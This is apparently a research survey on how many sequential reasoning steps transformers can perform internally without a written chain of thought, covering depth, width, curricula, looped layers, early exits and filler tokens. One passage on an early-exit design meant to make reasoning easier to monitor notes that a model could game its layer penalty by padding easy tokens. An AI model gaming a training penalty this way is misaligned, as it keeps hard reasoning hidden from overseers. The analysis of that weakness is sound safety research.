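This is clearer in Z₆₀. Four-layer models without a chain of thought learned to add 128 numbers in one pass with full accuracy. Four-layer models that learned to write the running total were just as accurate, but their accuracy fell to chance (1/60) when He and colleagues erased the chain.

Parity gave the same result. The models with a chain were perfect at every length from 8 to 256, but scored at chance, between 0.493 and 0.509, once the chain was erased. Without a chain, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 0.997.

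A model can have enough depth to skip its chain and still depend on it. This is not surprising, because the last running product in the chain is the answer, so a model that has written a correct chain only has to copy that token. Its training error is then close to zero, and training puts little pressure on it to also learn to combine all the numbers in one pass.

However, the drop has another possible explanation. In training, the inputs to these models always had running products where the erased chain now has filler. A model might be able to add the numbers directly and still fail because the input is unfamiliar.

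The objection applies to Z₆₀, parity and short products in A₅, because a transformer could in principle answer these correctly with the filler in place. It does not affect the result for long products in A₅, since the theorem holds however a model was trained.

Random tokens help somewhat here because, if they are group elements, each one is familiar to the model even though the sequence is wrong. A model that copies the last token of such a chain is right one time in 60, which matches the accuracy that He and colleagues found. But accuracy alone does not show that the models were copying. We would also have to check whether their wrong answers matched the last random token.

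He and colleagues also built two transformers by hand to show how much can depend on the part of the model that reads the chain. Both write the same chain, which consists of the running products followed by many copies of the answer. The first transformer then gives the most common token as its answer. The second checks that the chain has the right form, and gives a fixed answer if it does not. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the first transformer stayed at 1.000 and the second fell to between 0.015 and 0.018, although both shuffled chains contained the same information.

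For this reason they treat a drop after shuffling or cutting a chain as evidence only about the reader. They make an exception for erasure, where they take a drop to show that the model needed the chain's content. That conclusion is too strong for Z₆₀, because the same network could answer without the chain if it had different weights from the ones tested.

He and colleagues also trained models from the start with a filler token in every chain position, and these models stayed at the guessing rate too. This result does not separate the two explanations, because the models were trained only on the final answer, and that kind of training failed even without filler. A gentler test is to change one written product into a different group element and see whether the answer changes to match, as Wang and colleagues did with their arithmetic task. The chain then still looks normal from one token to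 the next.

### Chains that skip steps

If four layers can combine 30 elements in one pass, a four-layer model should be able to write down only every second or every tenth running product and compute the rest internally. To test this, He and colleagues trained models on products of 16 to 128 elements in A₅, using chains that listed only every k-th running product. The models succeeded with the complete chain, but accuracy stayed at the guessing rate for every k above 1.

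He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input. But a chain that lists every second product does grow with the input, and the network only has to combine two new elements with the previous product at each step. Four layers are enough for that, so a lack of depth cannot be the cause, and they do not offer another explanation.

The model may have had too few targets to learn from. The skipped products never appear in training, and the models trained only on the final answer could not even add eight numbers. Or the model may have been unable to locate the right elements. In a complete chain, the next element is always the same distance back from the current position, and these models encode position in a way that makes fixed distances easy to learn. When the chain lists every second product, the distance shrinks by one with each written step, so attending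 a fixed distance back no longer works. Both explanations are guesses. One could test the first by keeping the short chain and adding the running products as targets at the input positions, where they worked well for the models without a chain.

Either way, a model with spare depth did not learn to use it between the written steps.

### Hops over memorized facts

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on short profiles of invented people, which contained facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert." The questions chained these facts together, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The prompt contained no facts, so the models had to retrieve them from their weights. The larger data set had 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller one had 250 people and 10 relations. The people formed five tiers, every relation led from one tier to the next,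 and all questions started in the bottom tier.

The models trained on every profile and a random selection of questions, and were tested on questions they had not seen. With 12 layers and enough training questions, they answered two-, three- and four-hop questions almost perfectly without a chain of thought, but the number of training questions they needed rose steeply with the number of hops. The smallest numbers that worked on the larger set were as follows.

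| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Training questions needed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The thresholds were sharp. With one million four-hop questions, half the number needed, accuracy was 6.3%. On the smaller set, compared with two hops, three hops took 5 times as many questions and four hops took 20 times as many. Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, which fits the numbers, though they tested only three hop counts.

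The large data requirement comes from the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of lookups. Yao and colleagues made a version of the four-hop task in which the first two relations were always the same. The model still had to look up four facts in a row, but 20,000 questions were enough. The requirement rose again as they allowed more relations in those two places.

Models with up to 770 million parameters needed as many training questions on the smaller set as the 12-layer model did. Training in order of difficulty helped much more. After training on two-hop questions and then three-hop questions, the model learned four hops on the larger set from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. When the easier questions were mixed in from the start, it still needed two million four-hop questions.

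To find out how many layers the task needs, Yao and colleagues trained models with two to five layers on the smaller set. For each task, they used the number of questions that had been enough for a 12-layer model. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing within the right tier gives 2%.

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
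| 4 hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

If we require 90% accuracy, two hops need three layers, three hops need four and four hops need five, so each additional hop needs one more layer. This is the linear growth Yao and colleagues report, but it depends on the accuracy threshold. Elsewhere in the paper they count a task as learned above 80%, and by that standard four layers are enough for both three and four hops. The shallow models might also have done better with more data. Yao and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary.

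Experiments on the internals of a 12-layer model support the idea that it does one lookup after another. The first used simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the people along the path of a four-hop question from the model's internal vectors. The probes could recover all four people only at the last position before the answer.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. So Yao and colleagues also took pairs of questions whose paths differed in a single person. They copied the last position's vector from one question into the other at a chosen layer and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. When the questions differed in the first person on the path, copying had the most effect in layer 1 and hardly any in deeper layers. For the second person the effect was mainly in layers 2 and 3, and for later people it was in deeper layers.

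### What the depth theorem assumes

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. If a transformer with L layers, width d, H attention heads per layer and p bits per number answers every k-hop question correctly, then for some sets of relations

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}.$$

The proof uses the word order of the questions. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, and attention in these models passes information only from left to right. The model therefore processes all the relations before it has any information about the name. Information about the relations can reach the last few positions only through attention. With H heads in each of L layers and pd bits per head, four such positions receive at most 4LpdH bits.

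Those bits must be enough to answer the question for any name, so they must distinguish all combinations of k relations that have different effects. Yao and colleagues construct two relations for which at least $(3/2)^k$ combinations have different effects. Distinguishing these takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must exceed k/2, which gives the bound.

The argument assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the name in the question. If it did, the name could influence which relations a head reads, and the head could pass on more useful information than the count allows. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way that attention dependent on the name would help, but they leave open whether the bound holds without it.

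The constants are a bigger problem for choosing a depth. For the 12-layer model, with a width of 768, 12 heads and an assumed 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only beyond 1.2 million hops. The theorem also applies only if there are at least two more people than hops, so in a world of 500 people the bound never requires more than one layer. The theorem shows that L × p × d × H has to grow in proportion to k for the worst relations, but it does not explain why four hops took about five layers.

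### Why some hops need a layer each

K-hop induction, the task Sanford and colleagues used, also looks like a series of lookups, yet each extra layer doubled the number of hops the model could follow. The difference is that the prompt in that task contains the links, so all positions can extend their links at once, before the network has computed which ones it will need.

In Yao and colleagues' task, the model stores the links in its weights and follows them at a single position. That position can look up Robert's teacher only after it has found Robert. To save a layer, the network would have to merge "instructor" and "teacher" into one relation before it has the name. That merged relation would be a table with an entry for each of the 100 people in a tier, which takes about 660 bits to write down.

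Merging is much easier in A₅. The product of two elements is again one of the group's 60 elements, so every partial result still takes only about six bits. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out more generally that the depth a tracking task needs does not have to grow with every step if several updates combine into one simple function.

A model can still merge facts if it has somewhere to store the results. For a graph of n nodes, Merrill and Sabharwal's path-finding construction adds n³ blank tokens to the prompt to hold partial results, or a million tokens for 100 nodes.

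A model could also memorize the merged facts. With 20 relations there are 400 pairs, so each tier of 100 people has 40,000 two-step facts, compared with 2,000 single-step ones. A model that stored all the two-step facts could answer a four-hop question in two lookups. Nothing suggests that the models of Yao and colleagues did this, but it means that a model doesn't necessarily need one layer per hop, even for memorized facts.

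In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) report another result consistent with separate lookups. They trained an eight-layer model on two-hop questions in which certain facts never served as the second hop. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even when it had used the same facts as a first hop. This is probably because each layer has its own weights. Training would then have to store a fact again in a later layer before that layer could look it up, so extra hops would need extra copies of the facts as well as extra layers.

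## Varying width and training

Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in how many sequential steps they can compute internally. In He and colleagues' models, the difference came from training with a target at every position. A chain of thought can help in a similar way during training, when the model first learns to write its steps and then gradually learns to answer without them. This works even in very shallow networks if they are wide enough.

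### Removing the chain bit by bit

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced this procedure in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They start with a model that writes its full chain, then keep training it while gradually deleting the chain from the training data. In their example, 12 × 34, the chain contains the partial products 48 and 360. They write every number with its last digit first, so the answer 408 becomes 8 0 4.

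| Stage | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

From stage 1 on, the model no longer writes the first 8, so it has to compute that digit internally if a later one depends on it. By stage 6, it has to compute the whole chain internally.

Real chains are longer, with 246 tokens for two nine-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data. When they removed 16 per pass on a seven-digit task, training failed. They also needed two tricks to keep training stable. They reset the optimizer at each removal, because the training objective changes abruptly and the optimizer would otherwise rely on gradient statistics from the previous stage. About 2% of the time, they also removed a few extra tokens, which gave the model some practice for the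 next stage.

Removing tokens from the right end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because late steps depend on earlier ones and the model has only a few positions between the remaining chain and the answer in which to compute them, whereas the work of early steps can spread over the whole input.

The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers.

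| Digits in each number | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

Both rows use the same network and answer in the same way, so the zeros can't be due to a lack of layers. With 11-digit numbers, though, the model never learned to do without the whole chain. The outcome also depends on the random seed, since one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in seed failed.

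*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) investigates why training on answers alone fails. A transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy when the chain of thought was gradually removed during training. The same network scored below 1% when trained on answers alone, and so did a 12-layer network.

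To compute a digit in the middle of the product, a model has to combine many pairs of digits and a carry. In the successful network, the first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at various positions in the sequence, and the second layer retrieves the ones needed for the current digit. The network trained on answers quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four digits in between.

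Bai and colleagues fixed this without any chain of thought by adding a second training target, the running sum behind each digit, which had to be readable from the network's internal vectors. The model then reached perfect accuracy. The running products that He and colleagues supplied at every position probably helped for the same reason.

### Counting without a chain

Multiplication is awkward for studying depth because it is hard to say how many dependent steps it contains. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead applied gradual removal to semiautomata, which are machines with a few states that read symbols one by one and change state by a fixed rule. Most of theirs are counters. The counter Cₙ adds each input to a running total and keeps the remainder after division by n. They also used S₃, the rearrangements of three objects, where the order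 of the inputs matters.

The model reads a starting state and T symbols, with T = 15, 20 or 25, and has to give the final state. For example, if C₇ starts at 0 and reads 3, 5, 6, 2, the states are 3, 1, 0 and 2, so the correct answer is 2. The main experiments used four layers, vectors of 512 numbers, and feed-forward networks with 2,048 hidden units.

| Stage | States in the training data | Inputs the first written state must combine |
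|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 1 0 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

At each stage, the first state the model writes covers one more input than in the previous stage, while each later state still requires one addition. For T = 25 there are 25 stages of 2,000 training steps each. Each step uses 128 new sequences, so a run uses 6.4 million. C₇ has about 10²¹ possible sequences of this length, so the model can't memorize the answers.

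Tsilivis and colleagues ran each setting 30 times. Most runs either solved the task or stayed near guessing, so they report the share of runs above 95% accuracy instead of an average. Models learned the task when trained with the full chain but not when trained on answers alone. Removing the chain from the left often produced a model that answered correctly without writing any intermediate state, including on S₃, for which they trained four times as long.

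In a comparison on C₃, C₅ and C₇, removing states from the left worked in about a third of the runs, and removing them from the right worked in none. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference to where the hard computation takes place. With removal from the left, it covers more and more inputs but always takes place right after the input. With removal from the right, it moves to a new position at every stage, and the network has to relearn where to do it.

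Some runs on counters succeeded even with a single layer. These used a different curriculum, in which the chain first lists every state, then every second state, then every third, and so on. He and colleagues had trained models for A₅ directly on chains that skip steps, and those models never did better than guessing. A₅ is much harder than a counter, but the success on counters suggests that a gradual approach might help on A₅ too.

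Training does not need a fixed order of stages. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on a random mixture of chain lengths, with a token in the prompt that gave the length of the answer. The same model could then answer directly or write its full chain depending on that token, with no change to its weights, so its chain is optional in the strict sense.

### Wider or deeper

If a network internalized a chain by performing one written step per layer, 25 steps would take about 25 layers. To see whether extra layers help, Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers on C₇ with T = 25, keeping the number of parameters about the same. Each cell gives the size of the vectors, followed by the number of hidden units in each feed-forward network.

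| Parameters in the layers | 4 layers | 10 layers | 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 512 / 4,096 | 512 / 1,024 | 344 / 512 |
| 12.5 million | 512 / 2,048 | 448 / 512 | 296 / 256 |
| 5 million | 376 / 1,024 | 332 / 128 | 216 / 64 |

(The parameter counts follow from the sizes. The paper's appendix has the labels of the two smaller groups the wrong way round.)

Internalization succeeded more often when the parameters went into width rather than depth, and the 25-layer networks were poorly suited to it. The pattern was the same for C₁₁ and C₁₃. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the missing steps across its width rather than across its layers.

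The comparison shows that width is the better use of a fixed budget on these tasks. Every deeper network is also narrower, so the results don't show that extra layers are useless. The 25-layer networks also have fewer attention heads, 86 instead of 128 in the largest group, and a separate experiment found that more heads raise the success rate even when the vectors stay the same size. All the networks had the same learning rate and number of training steps, which may not suit the deepest ones. A cleaner test would add layers while keeping the width fixed.

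### What width can store

These results are consistent with the theorem that no network of constant depth can solve long serial tasks, because counters like Z₆₀ are not serial in that sense. S₃ is also manageable. A rearrangement of three objects is a rotation, possibly combined with a flip, and each flip reverses the direction of the rotations after it. A network can therefore count the flips before each rotation and add up the rotations with the right signs.

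We can estimate how much width a counter needs in a single layer. Attention can average all the inputs, which gives their total. For C₇ with 25 inputs from 0 to 6, the total lies between 0 and 150. The feed-forward network then has to compute the remainder mod 7, which climbs from 0 to 6 and drops back 21 times over that range. The graph of this function has two corners per drop, and a simple feed-forward network needs about one hidden unit per corner, so 44 units are enough. A thousand inputs would take about 1,700. The number of units grows only in proportion to the input length, although the network also has to compute the average more precisely for longer inputs.

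Nobody has shown that the trained models work this way, but it would explain one of their weaknesses. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested their models on sequences with mostly large numbers. Models with a full chain did well, but models that had internalized the chain often failed, and accuracy fell further as more of the chain was removed. For C₇ and T = 25, the totals in training are around 75 and almost always between 45 and 105, while those in the test are around 120. A network that has learned the remainder only for totals it has seen would fail on this test, but one that adds one number at a time would be unaffected.

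Tsilivis and colleagues' explanation of which counters are hard is less convincing. C₁₁ and C₁₃ were harder to internalize than C₁₄, C₁₅ and C₁₆, and more generally, counters of prime size were the hardest. They prove that a network can split a counter into smaller ones, so that C₁₅ becomes a C₃ and a C₅ side by side, with a feed-forward width proportional to 3 + 5. A network can't split a prime this way, but it can't split 16 either, because 16 is a power of a single prime. C₁₆ should therefore be harder than C₁₁, but it was easier. The construction also needs five layers for 25 steps, and the networks that succeeded had fewer.

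Width is much less effective on A₅, where there is no total to compute. Suppose each layer uses a table to replace every block of m elements with their product. A₅ has 60 elements, so the table needs 60ᵐ entries. L layers can then combine mᴸ elements.

| Elements per block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table entries | 3,600 | 216,000 | 13 million | 778 million |
| Reach with four layers | 16 | 81 | 256 | 625 |

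At lengths of this order, width can make up for missing layers. But a product of N elements in L layers takes a table with

$$60^{\,N^{1/L}}$$

entries, which for any fixed L eventually grows faster than every power of N. With four layers, 10,000 elements would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries. With one layer, 25 elements would already take about 10⁴⁴. A cleverer network may need less than a full table, but if the conjecture behind the theorem is true, no polynomial amount of width is enough.

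He and colleagues' measurements, all at the same width, loosely fit this picture. The models' reach corresponds to blocks of 2.8 elements per layer with two layers, 2.3 with four and 1.8 with eight, so the shallower models combined more elements per layer. The eight-layer models fell short of plain pairwise combination, which would have reached 256.

A theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu from 2024 does state the trade-off between layers and width in numbers, but they are of no practical use. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) presents it, a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, d numbers per head and p bits per number must fail at a certain task of L dependent steps when

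$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where n is the length of the prompt. For the four-layer networks of Tsilivis and colleagues, with 128 heads of four numbers and an assumed 16 bits per number, this guarantees failure only for prompts of more than about 10²⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

On tasks that do not reduce to counting, depth seems to matter more. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained models to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". By a standard argument, no network of fixed depth can solve all such problems, just as with A₅. They found that deeper models came close to the accuracy of models with a chain on differently structured sets of rules and on larger problems, but that a chain was still necessary for proofs longer than those in training.

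Training on both ways of answering also helped their models. Each training example contained a direct answer and a chain, and a mask prevented each from attending to the other. In eight-layer models, this raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points on average when proofs were as long as in training, and by about 5 points when they were longer. The accuracy of answers with a chain hardly changed.

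### One layer for each stage

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a chain of thought can move into a network one layer at a time, a process the experiments on counters do not show. Their task is a harder version of parity, in which only k of the n input bits matter and the model must learn which. Without intermediate steps, no realistic amount of gradient-based training does better than guessing, although a network that can solve the task exists.

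The bits have the values 1 and −1, so the answer is the product of the k secret bits. The chain multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. With k = 16, it has eight results at the first level, then four, two and one, the last of which is the answer. Training takes four stages:

- In stage 1, the data contain all the results, and the first layer learns to multiply pairs of input bits.
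- In stage 2, zeros replace the eight results of the first level. The second layer learns to multiply the pairs that the first layer now computes internally.
- In stage 3, zeros also replace the next four results, and the third layer learns its level.
- In stage 4, only the answer remains, and the fourth layer learns to produce it.

Each stage removes about half of the remaining chain, so k secret bits take log₂ k stages and log₂ k layers, whereas Deng and colleagues' token-by-token removal would take about k stages. Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer network this way on 30 bits, 16 of them secret, and it reached 100% accuracy. After training, attention in every layer focused on the two correct values to multiply.

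The proof relies on several simplifications. Huang and colleagues fix in advance which layer handles which level and allow each position to read only from lower levels. They give the network a ready-made function that turns the average of two bits into their product. They also round the attention weights after every step, which keeps finished layers from changing. Removed results stay in the input as zeros, so the network still has a position for each one. The theorem shows that gradual removal can build a computation layer by layer, but an ordinary transformer may do something else.

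Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the same task with only one layer. Their network has a built-in function that gives the parity of any whole number, so attention only has to find the secret bits and add them up. The difference between one layer and log₂ k layers comes from how much each layer can compute after attention has gathered its inputs. A function that gives the parity of every sum up to k has about k corners, so an ordinary feed-forward network would need extra width to make up for having fewer layers.

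### Layers that go unused

Large pretrained models have dozens of layers, but they may not use them to perform more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and measured how later computations changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects. Skipping one in the second half changed the prediction at the current token but hardly affected later tokens. The second half therefore seems mainly to refine the current prediction rather than produce results that the model can build on.

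Csordás and colleagues also checked whether harder problems use deeper layers. They calculated the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens, and found it was about the same for questions with different numbers of hops and for mathematics problems of different difficulty. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since they used only 20 examples per level. Also, a model that doubles its pointers needs just one more layer for four hops than for two, which would barely change an average over all layers. Small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so unused depth is not a fixed property of transformers.

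In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) measured how many serial steps 13 pretrained models could follow. They gave the models programs of assignments like a=7, b=a, c=b, with several such chains mixed together, and asked for one variable's value. The models reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, counting the first. Two models from the same family, with 32 and 64 layers, both followed about 2.6 lines.

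Jin and colleagues then added a small adapter before one layer of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer open model from Alibaba, and trained only the adapter. It replaces the vector h at each position with

$$s\,h + B A h,$$

where A compresses the vector's 4,096 numbers to eight, B expands them again, and s is a single number. That makes 65,537 trainable numbers, less than 0.01% of the model. On programs with two chains of 24 lines each, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%. After training on longer programs, the model could follow 50 lines.

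The model's original attention heads must be doing the lookups, because the adapter changes each position separately and can't carry information from one line to another. Jin and colleagues used probes to measure how many lines the model had traced back to their starting value after each layer. Without the adapter, the model got to the fourth line at layer 17 and went no further. With the adapter, it had traced five lines after layer 16 and all 16 after layer 22. When they blocked each line's attention to the line it refers to, accuracy fell to chance if the block was in layers 14 to 22 but barely changed if it was in layers 23 to 29.

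The adapter therefore has to come before the layers that do this work. The model followed about 20 lines with the adapter before layer 20, but only about five with it before layer 21. The gain is also fairly specific. Accuracy on 24 lines fell to 76.5% when the lines of the two chains came in a less regular order, and each new task format needed its own adapter.

Jin and colleagues repeated the procedure on earlier versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from its training. With an adapter, the model had a reach of about 10 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and about 24 after 336 billion. Without an adapter, its reach stayed below two lines throughout, so testing only the unmodified model would have missed the increase.

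A model's need for a chain can therefore change even when its layers stay the same. Qwen3-8B needs to write out its steps for a 24-line program, but adding 65,537 parameters removes that need. Researchers therefore have to measure reach again after any further training. If a model fails without a chain, it is worth trying intermediate targets or gradually removing the chain before concluding that the model has too few layers.

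## Loops, early exits and filler tokens

We can change how much computation a model does before it answers without changing the number of layers it stores. We can run the same layers several times (loops), stop before the last layer (early exits), or put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer (filler tokens). Loops and early exits change how many layers information passes through before the next token. Filler tokens don't change that number, but they give each layer more positions to work on.

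### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the output of its layers back into those same layers before it produces a token. If f stands for a block of L layers and h for the vectors at all positions, the model computes

$$h^{(r+1)} = f\big(h^{(r)}\big), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1,$$

so information passes through L × R layers although the model stores only L. Tsilivis and colleagues had to make their deeper networks narrower to keep the number of parameters equal. With loops, an experimenter can add depth while both the width and the number of parameters stay the same.

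*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) looped a block of four layers between one and eight times. The task resembles the hops over memorized facts that Yao and colleagues studied, with 200 entities and 10 relations. The prompt names one entity followed by k relations, and the model must immediately give the entity at the end of the path. Training started with single facts and two-hop questions. Each time a model reached 95% on new questions, the researchers added questions with one more hop, and they stopped when the model could no longer reach 95%.

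The four-layer model learned only two or three hops when its layers ran once. It learned 13 hops with six loops and 16 with seven. With eight loops, or 32 layers of computation, it still learned 16 hops, which is two layers per hop. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 separate layers did better than the four-layer model without looping, but worse than looped models with the same total depth.

The number of loops can also change after training. Models tested with their usual number of loops failed on questions with more hops than they had learned, but extra loops took the eight-loop model from 16 hops to 24 and the six-loop model from 13 to 17. Extra loops didn't help models trained with four loops or fewer. The eight-loop model had also been trained on harder questions, so Kohli and colleagues repeated the comparison after training all models on questions of up to 12 hops. The six-loop model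 then reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19.

As the model runs more loops, the right answer's lead in score over its closest rival grows, peaks and then shrinks, so extra loops eventually do harm. The peak is lower for questions with more hops, which leaves less room for extra loops to help. Drawing the number of loops at random for each training batch slowed the decline. The results also depended on initializing each block so that it passes its input through unchanged. With the usual random starting weights, five runs that differed only in their seed behaved very differently.

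An earlier version of the task gave much stronger results, with models trained on up to 40 hops seeming to solve 80. But different entities could lead to the same next entity, so paths from different starting points merged, and after enough hops the last few relations almost determined the answer. A question with 80 hops can therefore have a serial demand of only a few. Kohli and colleagues noticed this when they swapped in internal vectors from other questions and found that only the end of the list of relations mattered much. They then made every relation a permutation, so that different starting points always lead to different answers.

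### Using a fact twice

Loops also help with a problem that has little to do with the number of steps. Ye and colleagues found that a model has trouble using a fact as the second hop if that fact never served as one in training. A looped model reuses the same weights, so it doesn't need another copy of the fact in its later layers.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 facts, 5% of which never appeared in any two-hop training question. A model with four layers run once could not combine those facts, and neither could a model with eight separate layers. A model with four layers run twice learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and running the layers four times reduced this to about 2,000.

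But an ordinary model can learn this too. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a standard eight-layer GPT-2-style model and changed only how the training data presented the facts. Each fact appeared a second time with a placeholder token that shifted it to the position where a two-hop question needs its second fact. The model then also learned to combine the held-out facts, which never appeared in two-hop questions during training. It did not learn this when only the held-out facts were repeated with the placeholder, and it failed on all questions when training contained no two-hop questions.

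Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the held-out facts to the ones the model has learned to combine. They tested only two hops, and longer questions would presumably need a placeholder format for every position. But eight layers were evidently deep enough for two hops all along. A model that fails to combine memorized facts may still be deep enough, which is a reason to put the facts in the prompt when testing the effect of depth.

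### Pretrained models that loop

Ouro and Huginn are looped language models pretrained on ordinary text. Ouro comes in two sizes, with 24 and 48 layers per loop, and ran four loops during training. Huginn repeats a core of four layers, on average 32 times during training. Jin and colleagues tested both on the same kind of assignment programs they had given their standard models and measured how many lines each could follow.

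| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 24 layers per loop | 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ouro, 48 layers per loop | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Huginn followed 1.4 to 1.6 lines whether it ran 8, 16 or 32 loops. The larger Ouro passes information through 240 layers in five loops, but it followed fewer lines than Qwen3-8B, which followed 3.1 with 36 layers.

With a small adapter like the one that extended Qwen3-8B, the smaller Ouro could follow many more lines, reaching 60 after four loops and at least 160 after eight. An adapter that acted only in the first loop was enough for about 25 lines, so the unmodified later loops can continue the computation once something has started it. Jin and colleagues also looped part of a standard model, Qwen3-8B. With an adapter, repeating layers 14 to 22 raised accuracy on 64-line programs from 34% with no repeat to 66% with one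 and 92% with two.

The models of Kohli and colleagues learned to use their loops because the training questions required it. Ouro and Huginn were trained on ordinary text, which apparently seldom required them to follow long chains of references in one pass.

### Stopping before the last layer

If loops can make a written chain unnecessary, removing layers should make it necessary again. A model that uses fewer layers per token can complete fewer steps internally, so it has to write more of them down. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) want to use this to move hidden computation into readable text.

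A small exit unit after every fifth layer outputs a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, the vector at that position skips the remaining layers and goes to the step that predicts the next token. In the first of two training stages, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. The exit unit learns to output a high probability of stopping where an intermediate layer already gives nearly the same prediction as the last one. The model also learns to keep producing the teacher's predictions.

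The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot (\text{average exit layer}) - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the first term rewards correct answers and the last keeps the model's output close to that of the original. A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to stop early, even at some cost in accuracy.

Pavlova and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, with questions about what the characters in a story know and believe. Over five runs, the average share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%, and accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%. The model has 36 layers, so this drop is about one layer per token. It mostly skipped layers at the end of the network, and it stopped earlier on very predictable tokens, such as the second half of "walkie-talkie". The accuracy gain is not evidence that stopping early helps, because training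 also rewarded correct answers and each test used only 60 questions.

These results are preliminary, and Pavlova and colleagues have not tested whether the written reasoning became more faithful or easier to monitor. I don't expect saving one layer to change much. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B has mostly finished following references by layer 22, so exits would probably have to come before that layer to shorten its serial reach. The penalty also applies to the average over all tokens, so a model could lower the penalty by writing more easy words while still using every layer where the reasoning is hard.

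### Tokens without content

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, carry no information about the problem. The experimenter puts them after the question, and the model has to answer immediately after them.

With each filler token, every layer computes a vector at one more position. That vector can draw on the whole question and hold a partial result for the final position to use. But the filler text is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. In the earlier example with three assignments, the one-layer model got its answer by writing c=a and reading it back. If we replace that line with a dot, the vector computed at the dot may still hold "same as a", but only a second layer could read it.

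The extra room can nonetheless save steps, much as extra width can, and as the blank tokens do in Merrill and Sabharwal's path-finding construction.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on 907 fairly easy competition math problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before its answer. Dots, lorem ipsum and stating the problem five times all worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%.

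The gain is too large to be chance, and it can't come from new information about the problem. Nor can it be explained by the instructions telling the model that the filler gave it extra space to process the problem, because the prompt with repeated problems had no such instructions and helped just as much. So the model seems to use the additional positions for computation.

Not every model benefits from filler tokens. Filler made no clear difference to GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3. It cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the arithmetic problems from 53% to 32%, although ten copies of the problem raised it to 68%. More filler is not always better. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on arithmetic after counting to 1,000 than after counting to 100.

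These results don't show that filler lets a model take more steps in sequence, since many of the problems contain calculations that can run in parallel. Greenblatt leaves open whether the benefit extends beyond arithmetic. Filler is a poor substitute for a real chain of thought, with which Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the same problems.

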